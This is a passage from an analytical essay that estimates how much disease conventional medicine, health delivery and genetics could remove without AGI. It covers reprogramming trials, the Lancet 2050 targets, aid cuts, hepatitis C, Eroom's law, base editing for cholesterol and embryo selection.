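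The scientists whom Lifespan.io interviewed mostly accepted the trend but objected to the forecast. De Grey agreed that lifespans will not rise by more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but said the paper gave no basis for calling such breakthroughs implausible. Mark Hamalainen, of the Longevity Biotech Fellowship, thought the title should have said that radical extension is implausible under the present way of doing research. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies the biology of ageing, put the natural limit for a whole population at around 100, and thought healthy living could bring people much closer to it. Steven Austad, another biologist, bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. He says the paper changes nothing, because both men always agreed that he could win only if someone found a way to slow ageing, probably by the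 middle of this century.

These critics are right that a past trend cannot rule out a kind of medicine that did not exist at the time. Olshansky doesn't really claim otherwise. He told his university, "This is a glass ceiling, not a brick wall," and he wants more research on slowing ageing. But his evidence is a strong reason not to expect large gains from more of the same medicine, however fast it comes, because medicine advanced rapidly throughout the period in which increases in life expectancy slowed.

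### Evidence that treatment can change ageing

Researchers can already slow ageing in animals. Silencing a single gene nearly doubles a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin all postpone the diseases of old age in animals and raise their maximum lifespan. He concludes that the apparent human limit of about 122 years exists only because nobody has yet applied such treatments to people. He may be right, but a method that works in a short-lived animal may do much less for a species that already lives eighty years.

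The evidence on drugs in people is weaker. Ellison and colleagues used metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, as their example of a treatment that might act on ageing. Their figures came from a study of 41,204 diabetic men with an average age of 75. It linked five years on the drug to reductions of 42% to 71% in dementia, cancer, depression, frailty and cardiovascular disease. Effects that large suggest that the men who took metformin differed from the others in some other way, which an observational study cannot rule out. Ellison and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold for women, younger people or people without diabetes. Even if metformin caused all of these reductions, they would raise life expectancy at birth by only 2.9 years.

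A randomised trial would settle the matter, but it would have to be very large. A drug that lowered death rates by 10% would add 1.2 years of life. If researchers gave such a drug to 10,000 people aged about 70 and a placebo to another 10,000, after five years they might count about 900 deaths in the drug group and 1,000 in the placebo group. Chance alone could easily produce half of that difference.

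Cell reprogramming is a more direct attempt at rejuvenation. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. A body made of stem cells could not function, so Sinclair's laboratory tried a partial version. It left out the gene most closely tied to cancer and briefly switched on the other three, hoping to make old cells work like young ones while keeping them the same type of cell. The method restored vision in mice and then in nonhuman primates, as Griffin (2026) recounts in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*.

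The first human trial began this year. The US Food and Drug Administration gave permission in January to Life Biosciences, the company Sinclair co-founded, and *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported in June that doctors had treated the first participant. The treatment, ER-100, is for two diseases that damage the optic nerve. Doctors inject one eye with a harmless virus that carries the three genes into the eye's cells. The patient then takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, every day for eight weeks, and the genes are active only while the drug is present.

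In October the company released results for three glaucoma patients, all of whom had received the lowest dose. DeepTech, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) that after 56 days two showed signs of a wider field of vision and none had suffered a serious side effect. That is encouraging, since existing treatments slow glaucoma but do little to restore lost sight. But the improvements were at particular points in the visual field, and it is not yet clear whether they will last once the patients stop taking doxycycline, or whether the patients will do better on an eye chart. The trial will enrol at most 18 people.

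Even a completely successful eye treatment would leave most of the problem of ageing unsolved. The eye is small and easy to inject, and doctors can measure its function repeatedly. To lower a person's risk of dying, a treatment would have to reach the heart, blood vessels, brain and immune system without causing cancer in any of them.

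## What existing treatments and conventional research can deliver

Deaths could fall without AGI if health services gave more people existing treatments, or if researchers kept finding new ones at about the present rate. Any gains from either belong in the baseline against which AGI's medical benefits are measured.

### Treatments that do not reach people

In *Global health 2050*, a commission of economists and doctors convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* gives an ambitious estimate of what health services could do (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024). It argues that between 2019 and 2050 most countries could halve the chance of dying before age 70. At 2019 death rates, a newborn had a 31% chance of dying before that age, and halving it would bring the whole world to about the level that Western Europe and Canada had already reached. Roughly 28 million of the 60 million deaths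 in 2023 came before 70, so halving death rates would postpone some 14 million deaths a year.

The commission wants governments to concentrate on 15 conditions. Eight are infections or health problems linked to birth, such as tuberculosis, malaria and newborn disorders. The other seven are groups of chronic diseases and injuries, including heart disease, diabetes, road crashes and suicide. Together the 15 account for about 80% of the gap in life expectancy between most regions and the best-performing one. Most of the remedies are old and cheap: vaccines, antibiotics, blood pressure pills, competent care at birth and high taxes on tobacco. But the plan also relies on some new drugs and vaccines, so its benefits would not come only from delivering existing treatments.

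Halving the risk of premature death by 2050 requires reducing it by 2.2% a year. In *Halving premature death and improving quality of life at all ages*, Norheim, Chang and colleagues (2024) calculated how fast countries were reducing this risk before the pandemic.

| Country | Chance of dying before 70, 2019 | Yearly fall, 2010–2019 | Fall by 2050 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 12% | 3.9% | 71% |
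| Bangladesh | 32% | 2.8% | 58% |
| Ethiopia | 42% | 2.4% | 52% |
| China | 21% | 1.9% | 44% |
| India | 37% | 1.3% | 33% |
| Nigeria | 63% | 0.3% | 9% |
| United States | 22% | Rise of 0.1% | Rise of 3% |
| **World** | **31%** | **1.3%** | **33%** |

Only seven of the 30 most populous countries were improving fast enough to meet the goal of halving premature death. Norheim and colleagues still call the goal feasible because 34 countries, including China, Iran, Italy and Japan, have achieved such a halving within 31 years. Some of these countries started from unusual conditions, though. Viet Nam's halving, from 1972 to 1995, began during a war, and from 2010 to 2019 the country improved by only 0.4% a year.

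Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018) used a different method to count the people who die for lack of decent care in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*. For 61 treatable conditions, they compared the share of patients who died in 137 low- and middle-income countries with the share in 23 rich countries that have strong health systems. They found 15.6 million excess deaths in 2016. Public health measures such as clean air and safer roads could have prevented about 7 million, and good medical care could have prevented the other 8.6 million. Of those 8.6 million people, 3.6 million never used the care they needed and 5 million received care that was not good enough.

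Getting people to a clinic may achieve little. Kruk and colleagues describe an Indian programme that paid women to give birth in health facilities. More than 50 million women did so, but survival did not improve for mothers or newborns, partly because many clinics had nobody who could handle complications.

The figure of 8.6 million deaths is probably somewhat high as a measure of what better care could prevent, because patients in poor countries often arrive later and in worse general health than patients in rich ones, but it also leaves out most deaths after 75. A newer paper, *Healthcare Access vs. Quality Healthcare*, estimates that lack of access caused 3.5 million deaths in 2024 and poor care caused 6 million. These numbers are partly projections, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but their total is similar in size to the earlier figure.

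### Children and the aid cuts

Young children have gained more than anyone from the spread of known treatments. Deaths before the age of five fell from 93 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 39 in 2020, according to *Amenable Mortality in Children under 5*, and more than half of the remaining deaths are due to conditions that simple, affordable measures could prevent or treat. Jamison and colleagues cite an estimate that the spread of new health technologies explains about 80% of the decline in 95 poorer countries. *A critical pathway to reducing maternal, newborn and child mortality* (Langlois, Gasparri and colleagues, 2024) reports that progress has slowed or stalled since 2015. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation forecast that child deaths would rise that year for the first time this century.

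Foreign aid paid for much of the earlier progress. *Financing the transition* reports that health aid fell by about 21% in 2025, mostly because the United States cut its contribution by 67%. The US government also dissolved its aid agency, USAID. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* found that, across 133 countries and territories, high USAID funding was associated with a 15% lower death rate overall and a 32% lower rate among young children. If the funding caused those differences, it prevented about 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021.

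The same study forecast 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if USAID's programmes almost entirely disappeared. The forecast for a milder scenario, in which aid from all donors shrinks by 11% a year, is 9.4 million, with a range of 6.2 to 12.6 million. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, published in October 2026, presents both forecasts. The totals overlap, so adding them would count some deaths twice. They also depend on statistical comparisons between countries, so some of the improvements attributed to aid may have had other causes. Models of single diseases are less prone to this problem, and their estimates are also large. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* estimates 4.1 million additional AIDS deaths between 2025 and 2030 if all US funding stopped and nobody replaced it, though its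 six HIV models range from 1.6 to 6.6 million.

Even the milder forecast is more than 1.5 million deaths a year, compared with the 620,000 that would result from a year's delay if AGI prevented one death in a hundred. A few budget decisions may therefore cause more deaths each year than such a delay would, and reversing them requires no new science.

### Hepatitis C

The hepatitis C virus spreads through blood and slowly scars the liver, which can lead to liver failure or cancer decades later. The older treatment took up to a year, had miserable side effects and often failed. Starting in late 2013, regulators approved pills that attack the virus directly, and a 12-week course now cures about 95% of patients who take it.

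Yet 47 million people still had the infection in 2024, and about 240,000 died of it (uncertainty range 160,000 to 370,000), according to the World Health Organization's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026*. Only 20% of the 68 million people eligible for the pills since 2015 have had them. Over the same period, the number of infected people fell by 20% and deaths fell by 12%. The number of infected people is falling by about 1.3 million a year, and at that pace clearing the remaining infections would take another 36 years.

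Diagnosis is the largest obstacle. The infection usually causes no symptoms until the liver is badly damaged, and most of the 47 million do not know they have it. WHO also counts 11 million people who have been diagnosed but not treated. Price was a serious barrier at first, when the best-known pill cost $84,000 a course in the United States, but generics now cost a tiny fraction of that in many poorer countries. People also continue to be infected and reinfected. About 900,000 people caught the virus in 2024, only 8% fewer than in 2015, and 44% of new infections are among people who inject drugs, whom health services often fail to reach.

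Rich countries have not solved the problem either. Introducing a debate about AI and cancer, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas cites US government figures showing that about two-thirds of hepatitis C patients do not get proper treatment (Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*). Egypt had the same medicine as other countries and far less money, but it did much better because it was better organised. It once had one of the world's highest infection rates. It bargained for cheap drugs, made its own generics, screened tens of millions of adults and treated more than four million.

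### How long adoption takes

The time a treatment takes to go from approval to wide use varies greatly. People often say that research takes 17 years to reach routine medical practice, but Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant found in 2011 that the studies behind that number had measured different intervals, so the number is a poor guide to any particular treatment.

| Treatment | First available | Reach |
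|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure drugs | 1950s and 1960s | About one in five people with high blood pressure has it under control |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1980s, widely from the 1990s | 84% of infants get three doses, 45% get the dose due at birth |
| Combination drugs for HIV | 1996 | About three-quarters of people with HIV in 2024 |
| Hepatitis C pills | 2013–2015 | 20% of eligible people by 2024 |
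| COVID-19 vaccines | December 2020 | More than half the world had a dose within about a year |

Governments can shorten the wait for a treatment when they are frightened enough, as they were of COVID-19, or when donors pay, as they did for HIV. Otherwise, a wait of one to three decades is common worldwide. Even after a treatment arrives, deaths may take longer to fall. The hepatitis B vaccine mostly protects babies from liver disease that would have killed them in middle age. That is why deaths from the virus rose by 17% between 2015 and 2024, to 1.1 million, even though new chronic infections fell by 32%.

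Delaying AGI can still harm patients even if new treatments are adopted slowly. If every cure takes 15 years to spread, one found a year later reaches patients a year later. But slow adoption also pushes the benefits of AGI further into the future, so many people now dying of disease would miss them even if AGI were rushed. It also gives conventional medicine more time to produce something as good.

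### Forecasts at the present pace

Global Burden of Disease researchers have forecast death and illness to 2050 in *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*. They project each cause separately from past trends, income, education, birth rates and risks such as smoking. They do not try to predict which drugs will appear, but assume in effect that medicine will keep lowering death rates much as it has in the past.

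On that assumption, global life expectancy rises from 73.6 years in 2022 to 78.2 in 2050. The yearly gain is 0.16 years, compared with 0.27 between 1990 and 2019. Annual deaths rise from 60 million to 91 million because there will be many more old people, but the age-standardised death rate falls by 26%. Age-standardised DALYs per person fall by 21%, or by 19% excluding COVID-19, which the forecasters assume will disappear by 2030.

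The researchers also calculated that DALYs would fall by 34%, again leaving out COVID-19, if the world vaccinated every child and eliminated many risks by 2050, including smoking, bad diets, obesity, high blood pressure, dirty water and child malnutrition. They ignored cost and feasibility, so this is close to the most that prevention could achieve. The forecasts could also be too hopeful. Jamison and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that a new pandemic will kill at least 25 million people before 2050.

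Forecasts show a similar slowdown for people born in rich countries between 1939 and 2000, and it doesn't seem to come from faulty methods. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, tested five of their six methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans are mostly known. Some of the methods underestimated survival, but by too little to explain the slowdown.

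For the argument about AGI, the most useful result is that life expectancy in Switzerland would rise more slowly than it once did even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast. It rose by 0.52 years per year of birth for people born between 1900 and 1938. The forecast for later generations is 0.20, or 0.32 if death rates fall twice as fast. More than half of the slowdown comes from ages under five, where rich countries have little left to gain.

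Trend forecasts have been wrong before. According to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, many experts in the 1960s thought death rates had little further to fall, but deaths from heart disease and stroke then dropped steeply. The paper suggests that advances against cancer and dementia could bring a similarly unexpected decline.

### The record on heart disease, cancer and vaccines

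The fall in deaths from heart disease is one of the great successes of conventional medicine. The American death rate from coronary disease halved between 1980 and 2000 through many improvements rather than a single discovery. Earl Ford and colleagues, who analysed the decline in 2007, attributed about 47% of it to treatments such as clot-dissolving drugs and bypass surgery, and 44% to changes in risk factors, including lower cholesterol, lower blood pressure and less smoking.

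Progress against cancer has been slower. The American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, largely because people smoke less, with help from screening and better drugs. The worldwide outlook is worse. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* forecasts that between 2024 and 2050 annual deaths will grow from 10.6 million to 18.6 million and the age-standardised death rate will fall by only 5.6%, with an uncertainty interval from a 12.8% fall to a 4.6% rise.

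Vaccines have prevented an estimated 154 million deaths in 50 years, most of them among young children. New vaccines are still arriving, including two partly effective ones against malaria. But M72, a promising tuberculosis vaccine candidate, took more than 19 years to get from early clinical studies to a large final-stage trial, and Jamison and colleagues give lack of money as a key reason. Greater skill at designing vaccines would not have shortened that wait much, because M72 had already been designed.

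GLP-1 drugs are the best recent reason for optimism. They imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. The first went on sale in 2005 for diabetes, and the best known, semaglutide, was approved in the US for weight loss in 2021. In the SELECT trial, researchers gave semaglutide or a placebo to 17,604 people who had heart disease and were overweight but did not have diabetes. Over about three years, the drug cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%, and deaths from all causes by 19%.

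If a 19% cut in the death rate lasted for life, it would add about 2.4 years by the Gompertz formula, slightly more than a cure for cancer would add to an average life. This estimate applies only to people who are similar to the trial's participants and keep taking the drug. Many patients stop within a year or two, and WHO projected in 2025 that fewer than a tenth of the people who could benefit would have access by 2030. Still, companies found these drugs without AGI, and forecasts based on trends up to 2021 can hardly have accounted for them.

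### Eroom's law

Discoveries of this kind have become far more expensive. In 2012 Jack Scannell, who studies the economics of drug research, and three colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall in 60 years. They named the pattern Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, the rule about the rapid improvement of computer chips. Companies produced about the same number of drugs each year but spent far more to do so.

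Scannell and colleagues offered four explanations. New drugs must improve on good older ones, most of which are now cheap. Regulators ask for more evidence after each scandal and seldom ask for less later. Companies with plenty of money hired too many people. Researchers moved from testing compounds in animals and patients to screening huge numbers of them against single molecules, which may be a worse way to predict what works in people.

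AGI would do nothing about the first of these, because generic statins already cost pennies and designing a competing drug wouldn't change that. Reforming trials and regulation might help with the second, with or without AGI. AGI might do a great deal about the last.

The decline stopped in about 2010. US regulators approved around 25 new drugs a year in the 2000s and have averaged about 50 since 2018. "Breaking Eroom's Law", a 2020 paper by Michael Ringel, Scannell and others, attributes the recovery to better evidence about which molecules to target, some of it from human genetics, and to a shift towards rare diseases and cancers, for which regulators accept smaller trials. That shift makes the recovery less impressive than it looks, because a drug for 2,000 patients counts as much in these statistics as semaglutide does. Approvals could double while the burden of disease hardly changed.

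### Low and high estimates

The next table gives estimates of how much of today's burden existing treatments and conventional research could remove. "Removed" means a fall in DALYs per person at a given age, compared with 2023. Total DALYs may still rise as populations grow and age.

| Disease group | Share of DALYs, 2023 | By 2035, low | By 2035, high | By 2050, low | By 2050, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
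| Infections, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions | 24% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 15% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 60% |
| Cancer | 10% | 3% | 15% | 6% | 30% |
| Other non-communicable diseases | 39% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Injuries | 11% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| **All causes** | **100%** | **6%** | **18%** | **15%** | **36%** |

The low figures mostly follow the forecasts. For infections and related conditions, the Global Burden of Disease forecast implies a fall of 38% by 2050 without COVID-19, and the low figure is based on the further assumption that the aid cuts delay progress by five years. The high figure is the result if the whole group improves as fast as child mortality did between 1990 and 2020.

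The forecasters attribute 35% of the gain in life expectancy, or about 1.6 years, to fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease. By the Gompertz formula, a gain of that size requires a 13% cut in all adult deaths, or about a 40% cut in cardiovascular deaths. The table uses 30% because people who survive a heart attack or stroke often live with the damage. The high estimate is based on the world repeating the progress the United States made against coronary disease after 1980. For cancer, the low estimate is the forecast fall in the death rate, and the high estimate uses the pace at which the American rate has fallen since 1991.

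The estimates for other non-communicable diseases, which include depression, back pain, dementia, diabetes and lung disease, are the least certain and matter most. Subtracting the expected progress on heart disease and cancer from the progress forecast for all non-communicable diseases leaves almost none. The 15% is a guess at what GLP-1 drugs, cleaner air and wider treatment of mental illness might achieve together. The high estimate for injuries is double the forecast.

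The same percentages applied to deaths instead of DALYs give a reduction of about 17% to 41% by 2050. By either measure, well over half of today's burden would remain for genetics, specialised AI or AGI to work on. About half of what remains would be in other non-communicable diseases, where conventional medicine can do the least.

### What could be done and what will be

A sceptic can object that the high estimates are wishful. Cheap blood pressure pills have been available for over half a century, yet most people who need them still don't have their blood pressure under control. Living in a rich country doesn't guarantee large gains either. In parts of the American South, life expectancy for men born in 2000 is less than two years higher than for men born in 1950, according to *All-Cause Mortality and Life Expectancy by Birth Cohort Across US States*. The sceptic concludes that if governments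 have neglected simple remedies for this long, nobody should subtract the benefits of those remedies from what AGI would add.

This is mostly right as a forecast, which is why the table includes a low estimate based on trends that already reflect decades of neglect. But neglect is not universal. In South Korea, deaths from causes that prevention or treatment can avoid fell by 65% in two decades, while other deaths fell by 37% (*Avoidable Mortality in Korea 1997–2001*). Egypt's campaign against hepatitis C and the worldwide fall in child deaths also resulted from government choices. For infections in the poorest countries, the aid cuts make the low estimate the more likely one. For heart disease, the result could well be in the middle, since the drugs are cheap and better ones have just appeared.

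The objection also applies to AGI, because a cure that AGI designed would depend on the same clinics, and patients would need the same diagnosis, money and follow-up. A perfect new drug for hepatitis C would save few of the people who now die of it, because the existing drug already works for those who get it. AGI might invent drugs that are easier to take. It might also make health services work better, but anyone who expects this has to explain how. The low baseline should be compared with AGI cures that spread at the usual pace, and the high baseline with AGI cures that governments hurry to deliver. It is unfair to compare AGI cures that reach everyone with ordinary medicine delivered as usual.

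## What genetics can deliver

Genetics could remove some of the disease that conventional medicine leaves behind, in three ways. Doctors have begun to repair or switch off genes in living patients. Drug companies can use genetic evidence to choose better drug targets, which would help people now alive, mostly from the 2040s. Parents can choose or edit embryos, but that helps only people not yet born, mostly after 2085.

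### Treating living patients

Some diseases come from a fault in a single gene. Gene therapy adds a working copy of the gene, usually carried by a harmless virus, while gene editing changes the patient's own DNA. CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen place. Base editing swaps one letter without cutting both strands, and prime editing can rewrite a short stretch.

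Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, in late 2023 for sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder (The New World's *Critical Mass* gives the background). Doctors remove the patient's blood-forming stem cells, edit them so that they make the fetal form of haemoglobin again, and return them after chemotherapy. In the main trial, nearly all patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. But Casgevy costs $2.2 million in the United States and requires a hospital that can do transplants. About half a million babies a year are born with the disease, more than three-quarters of them in sub-Saharan Africa, where few families can pay for the treatment or get to such a hospital.

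A faster kind of treatment began with KJ Muldoon, an American baby who could not make CPS1, an enzyme that helps clear ammonia from the body. The severe form of this condition kills many infants. Within six months, his doctors designed and made a base editor for his mutation. He received it in three infusions between February and April 2025, with fatty particles carrying it to his liver. After the first two, he could eat more protein and needed half as much ammonia-lowering medicine, according to *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*, and his only reported side effects were temporary rises in liver enzymes. A year later he was walking and talking. His doctor, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, says the treatment "isn't a cure" (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, 2026), and the hospital will keep monitoring him.

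Thousands of patients with other rare diseases then asked for help. Kiran Musunuru, who led the work with Ahrens-Nicklas, said that doctors could not yet treat most of them, because "we're only really able to target the liver" (NUCDF (2026)). The two planned a trial for 2026 that would admit children with any of seven related disorders and, as Scientific American reported, treat at least five of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed to count all versions of the editor as one drug, and said that success in as few as five to ten patients might be enough for approval. In October it issued guidance on these "plug and play" treatments (Jensen (2026), *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*). So regulators have already shortened one of the steps that AGI's discoveries would have to go through.

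In September 2026, a register kept by the SCGE Consortium, a US research network, listed 402 gene therapy trials. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* reports an approval for inherited hearing loss and a successful late-stage trial of a CRISPR drug for a rare swelling disorder. In October, doctors gave the first patient a prime-editing treatment for Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body (Delange 2026, *First patient receives prime editing therapy for Wilson's disease*). But in 2025, two teenage boys died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

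### One-time edits for high cholesterol

Most of these diseases are rare, but high cholesterol is not. The PCSK9 gene makes a protein that makes it harder for the liver to remove LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries. People born with a broken copy of the gene have low LDL all their lives and few heart attacks. VERVE-102, a base editor now owned by Eli Lilly, switches the gene off in liver cells with a single infusion.

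Eli Lilly's *A single dose of Lilly's PCSK9 base editor, VERVE-102, reduced PCSK9* (2026) gives interim results for 35 adults with early heart disease or an inherited form of high cholesterol. The highest dose lowered LDL by an average of 62%, and reductions have lasted up to 18 months in the people followed longest. Because the groups were small, results varied unevenly between doses, with LDL falling by 45% at one dose but only 33% at the next higher dose. Nobody died or had a serious side effect that the investigators attributed to the treatment, though CTSNet, a website for heart surgeons, reports some temporary rises in liver enzymes. Half the participants had been followed for less than about nine months. Lilly planned to begin a second-stage trial by the end of 2026.

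Verve, the developer, paused enrolment for an earlier version in 2024 after one patient's liver enzymes rose sharply and their platelet count fell (BioWorld). Verve suspected the fatty particles that carried the editor, and VERVE-102 uses different ones. So far, none of the 35 people given VERVE-102 has had a serious side effect, which is encouraging, but with so few people the true rate could still be as high as 8%. KJ's doctors could accept that sort of uncertainty because he might have died without treatment. People with high cholesterol can take pills instead, and nobody can yet undo the edit.

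Other trials target ANGPTL3, a gene that affects both LDL and triglycerides, another blood fat. In November 2025 Luke Laffin and colleagues reported on 15 people who received CTX310, a CRISPR treatment. The highest dose cut both fats by about half. One participant died suddenly about six months after receiving the lowest dose, and the investigators judged the death unrelated to the treatment. Lilly is also testing an ANGPTL3 editor, VERVE-201, in a trial that was still under way in May.

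The VERVE-102 investigators estimate that the 78 mg/dL LDL reduction in their trial would cut cardiovascular risk by more than half in most patients if it lasted 20 years, epocrates reports. That is plausible. In statin trials, lowering LDL by half as much, 39 mg/dL, prevented a little over a fifth of heart attacks and strokes within about five years. Studies of people with naturally low LDL suggest that having LDL 39 mg/dL lower for life prevents about half. A 78 mg/dL reduction would prevent about 40% over about five years and 75% over a lifetime.

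If such an edit halved deaths from ischaemic heart disease everywhere, life expectancy would rise by about 0.9 years, according to the Gompertz formula, because the disease causes about 15% of deaths. Statins and existing injections could deliver much of that gain if people took them. The edit's main advantage is that people wouldn't have to remember a daily pill for 40 years.

### Choosing better drug targets

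Only about one in ten drug programmes that reach human trials ends in approval, and failures account for most of the cost of developing drugs. A drug usually acts on one protein, called its target. Companies often discover only after years of trials that acting on the target does nothing for the disease.

Genetics can provide an earlier clue about which proteins drugs should target. A variant that weakens a gene acts much like a mild drug against that gene's protein, taken since conception. If people with the variant get less of a disease, a drug against the protein may prevent or treat it. PCSK9 became a target for this reason, and injections that block the protein have been on sale since 2015.

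Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much more often drug programmes succeed when genetic evidence supports them. They compared 29,476 target–disease pairs from a database of drug programmes with 81,939 known gene–trait links. They counted a programme as genetically supported if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3%. Supported programmes were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from the first human trial to the market. If 10% of all programmes succeed, that means success rates of roughly 23% for supported programmes and 9% for the rest.

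The advantage was greatest in the middle and late stages of testing, when researchers find out whether a drug works. It rose to a factor of 3.7 when the evidence came from single-gene diseases, where the responsible gene is usually clear. Evidence on common diseases comes mostly from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of large numbers of people and often identify only a region containing several genes. Variants with tiny effects predicted a drug's success as well as those with large effects. For example, common variants in the gene that statins target barely change cholesterol, but statins lower it a great deal.

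Researchers found most of the genetic evidence after companies had chosen their targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that it is therefore unclear how far the evidence would help companies pick successful targets in advance. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that evidence from single-gene diseases predicted later successes, but the case for common variants is weaker.

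Most genetic discoveries do not lead to drugs. Of 19 genes known to cause single-gene forms of diabetes or related conditions, four were targets of diabetes drugs on the market. The 862 genes that association studies had linked to type 2 diabetes included only three more such targets.

Companies have made little use of this evidence. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of the pairings in active trials, hardly more than the 4.2% among those no longer in development. If companies used evidence that mostly exists already to raise the share to half, and supported pairings kept their 2.6-fold advantage, the same number of trials would produce about two-thirds more approved drugs.

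The benefits of genetics would come slowly. Drug programmes that started from genetic evidence took an average of 13 years to go from the discovery to the first trial, and 21 years from the discovery to approval. Most of the known links between genes and diseases date from 2019 or later, so at that pace the resulting drugs would arrive in the 2040s. Faster laboratory research, with or without AGI, could shorten the first 13 years. The remaining eight or so depend mainly on trials and regulators.

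### Choosing embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already have their embryos tested for single-gene diseases. Some companies also offer polygenic scores, which estimate the risk of common diseases by adding up the effects of many variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the lowest risk.

A standard model shows how much this could achieve. Geneticists imagine that everyone has a liability to a disease, spread along a bell curve, and that people whose liability passes a threshold fall ill. Choosing the best of several embryos lowers the child's expected liability by

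*i* · *r* / √2 standard deviations.

Here *r*² is the share of the variation in liability that the score explains, and *i* is how far the best embryo lies from the average (1.16 for five embryos). The √2 appears because siblings differ less than unrelated people. If a score explains 10% of the variation, choosing among five embryos lowers liability by 0.26 standard deviations. For a heart disease with a 6% lifetime risk, that lowers the risk to about 3.3%.

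Although the risk is nearly halved, 97 of every 100 such children would have gained nothing, because they would have escaped the disease without selection or got it despite it. Real benefits would probably be smaller, because scores predict less well for people of non-European ancestry and many couples have fewer than five healthy embryos. Having more embryos helps little. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation that moving a trait by one standard deviation would take tens of thousands of embryos per couple.

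### Editing embryos

Visscher and colleagues calculated what gene editing could do instead. They took up to ten variants strongly linked to each disease, assumed that all of them cause it, and worked out the risk for a person who carried only the protective versions.

| Disease | Lifetime risk, unedited | Lifetime risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
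| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Risk falls most for diabetes and heart disease because some powerful protective variants are rare, so nearly everyone could benefit from them. A single edit to the APOE gene would cut the risk of Alzheimer's from 5% to 2.9%, only slightly lower than the 3.2% that embryo selection for the same gene could achieve now.

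These figures are close to a best case. Researchers know few of the causal variants for certain, and if the two most important of the ten for heart disease turned out not to be causal, the remaining risk would be more than three times as high. A variant that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. Editing can also damage DNA elsewhere, and the danger grows with the number of edits. Visscher and colleagues discuss these problems and guess that the technology is about 30 years away.

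Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell think even that is too generous. They replied in *Nature* with *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), arguing that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Their case is strong on present evidence, and results in adults give another reason for doubt. In the model, five edits to an embryo would lower LDL by 2 mmol/L. VERVE-102 has already achieved the same reduction in adults, who can consent to the risk and wait to see how others fare. A lifetime of low LDL would protect better than a few decades of it, but a person could have the infusion at 20.

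Laboratory work has since confirmed some of the dangers. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used base editing on single-cell embryos, none intended for pregnancy. The team's first draft reported no large deletions, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticizes news coverage for making the technique look safer than the evidence justified.

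The final version, published in September 2026, supported the complaint. It reported large deletions, though far fewer than CRISPR had caused. Some embryos were also mosaics, with different changes in different cells, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Egli concluded that the method is not yet safe for having children.

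No country currently permits heritable embryo editing, according to Medical Brief's *Risks and benefits of human genome editing unpacked in Australian study* (2025), but several start-ups are working towards it (Undark, 2026). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues against any use for at least ten years.

### When embryo methods would pay off

If selection became common in 2035, a child born that year would turn 50 in 2085, and only then reach the ages at which heart disease and cancer become major killers. Someone who is 30 today would be 89 by then. If editing arrived in 2055, as Visscher and colleagues suggest it might, the first edited children would turn 50 in 2105. Schizophrenia is an exception, since it usually begins in early adulthood, but it accounts for a small part of the total burden of disease.

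Embryo selection would benefit few children in any case, because IVF accounts for fewer than one birth in a hundred worldwide. If every IVF couple chose an embryo with half the usual risk of heart disease, the rate of the disease in that generation would fall by less than 0.5%.

These benefits count on the impersonal view but not on the existing-people view, because nobody who would receive them is alive yet. Even on the impersonal view, they arrive too late to reduce the number of people who die waiting for AGI in the next few decades.

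The table below estimates what genetics could add to the gains from conventional medicine.

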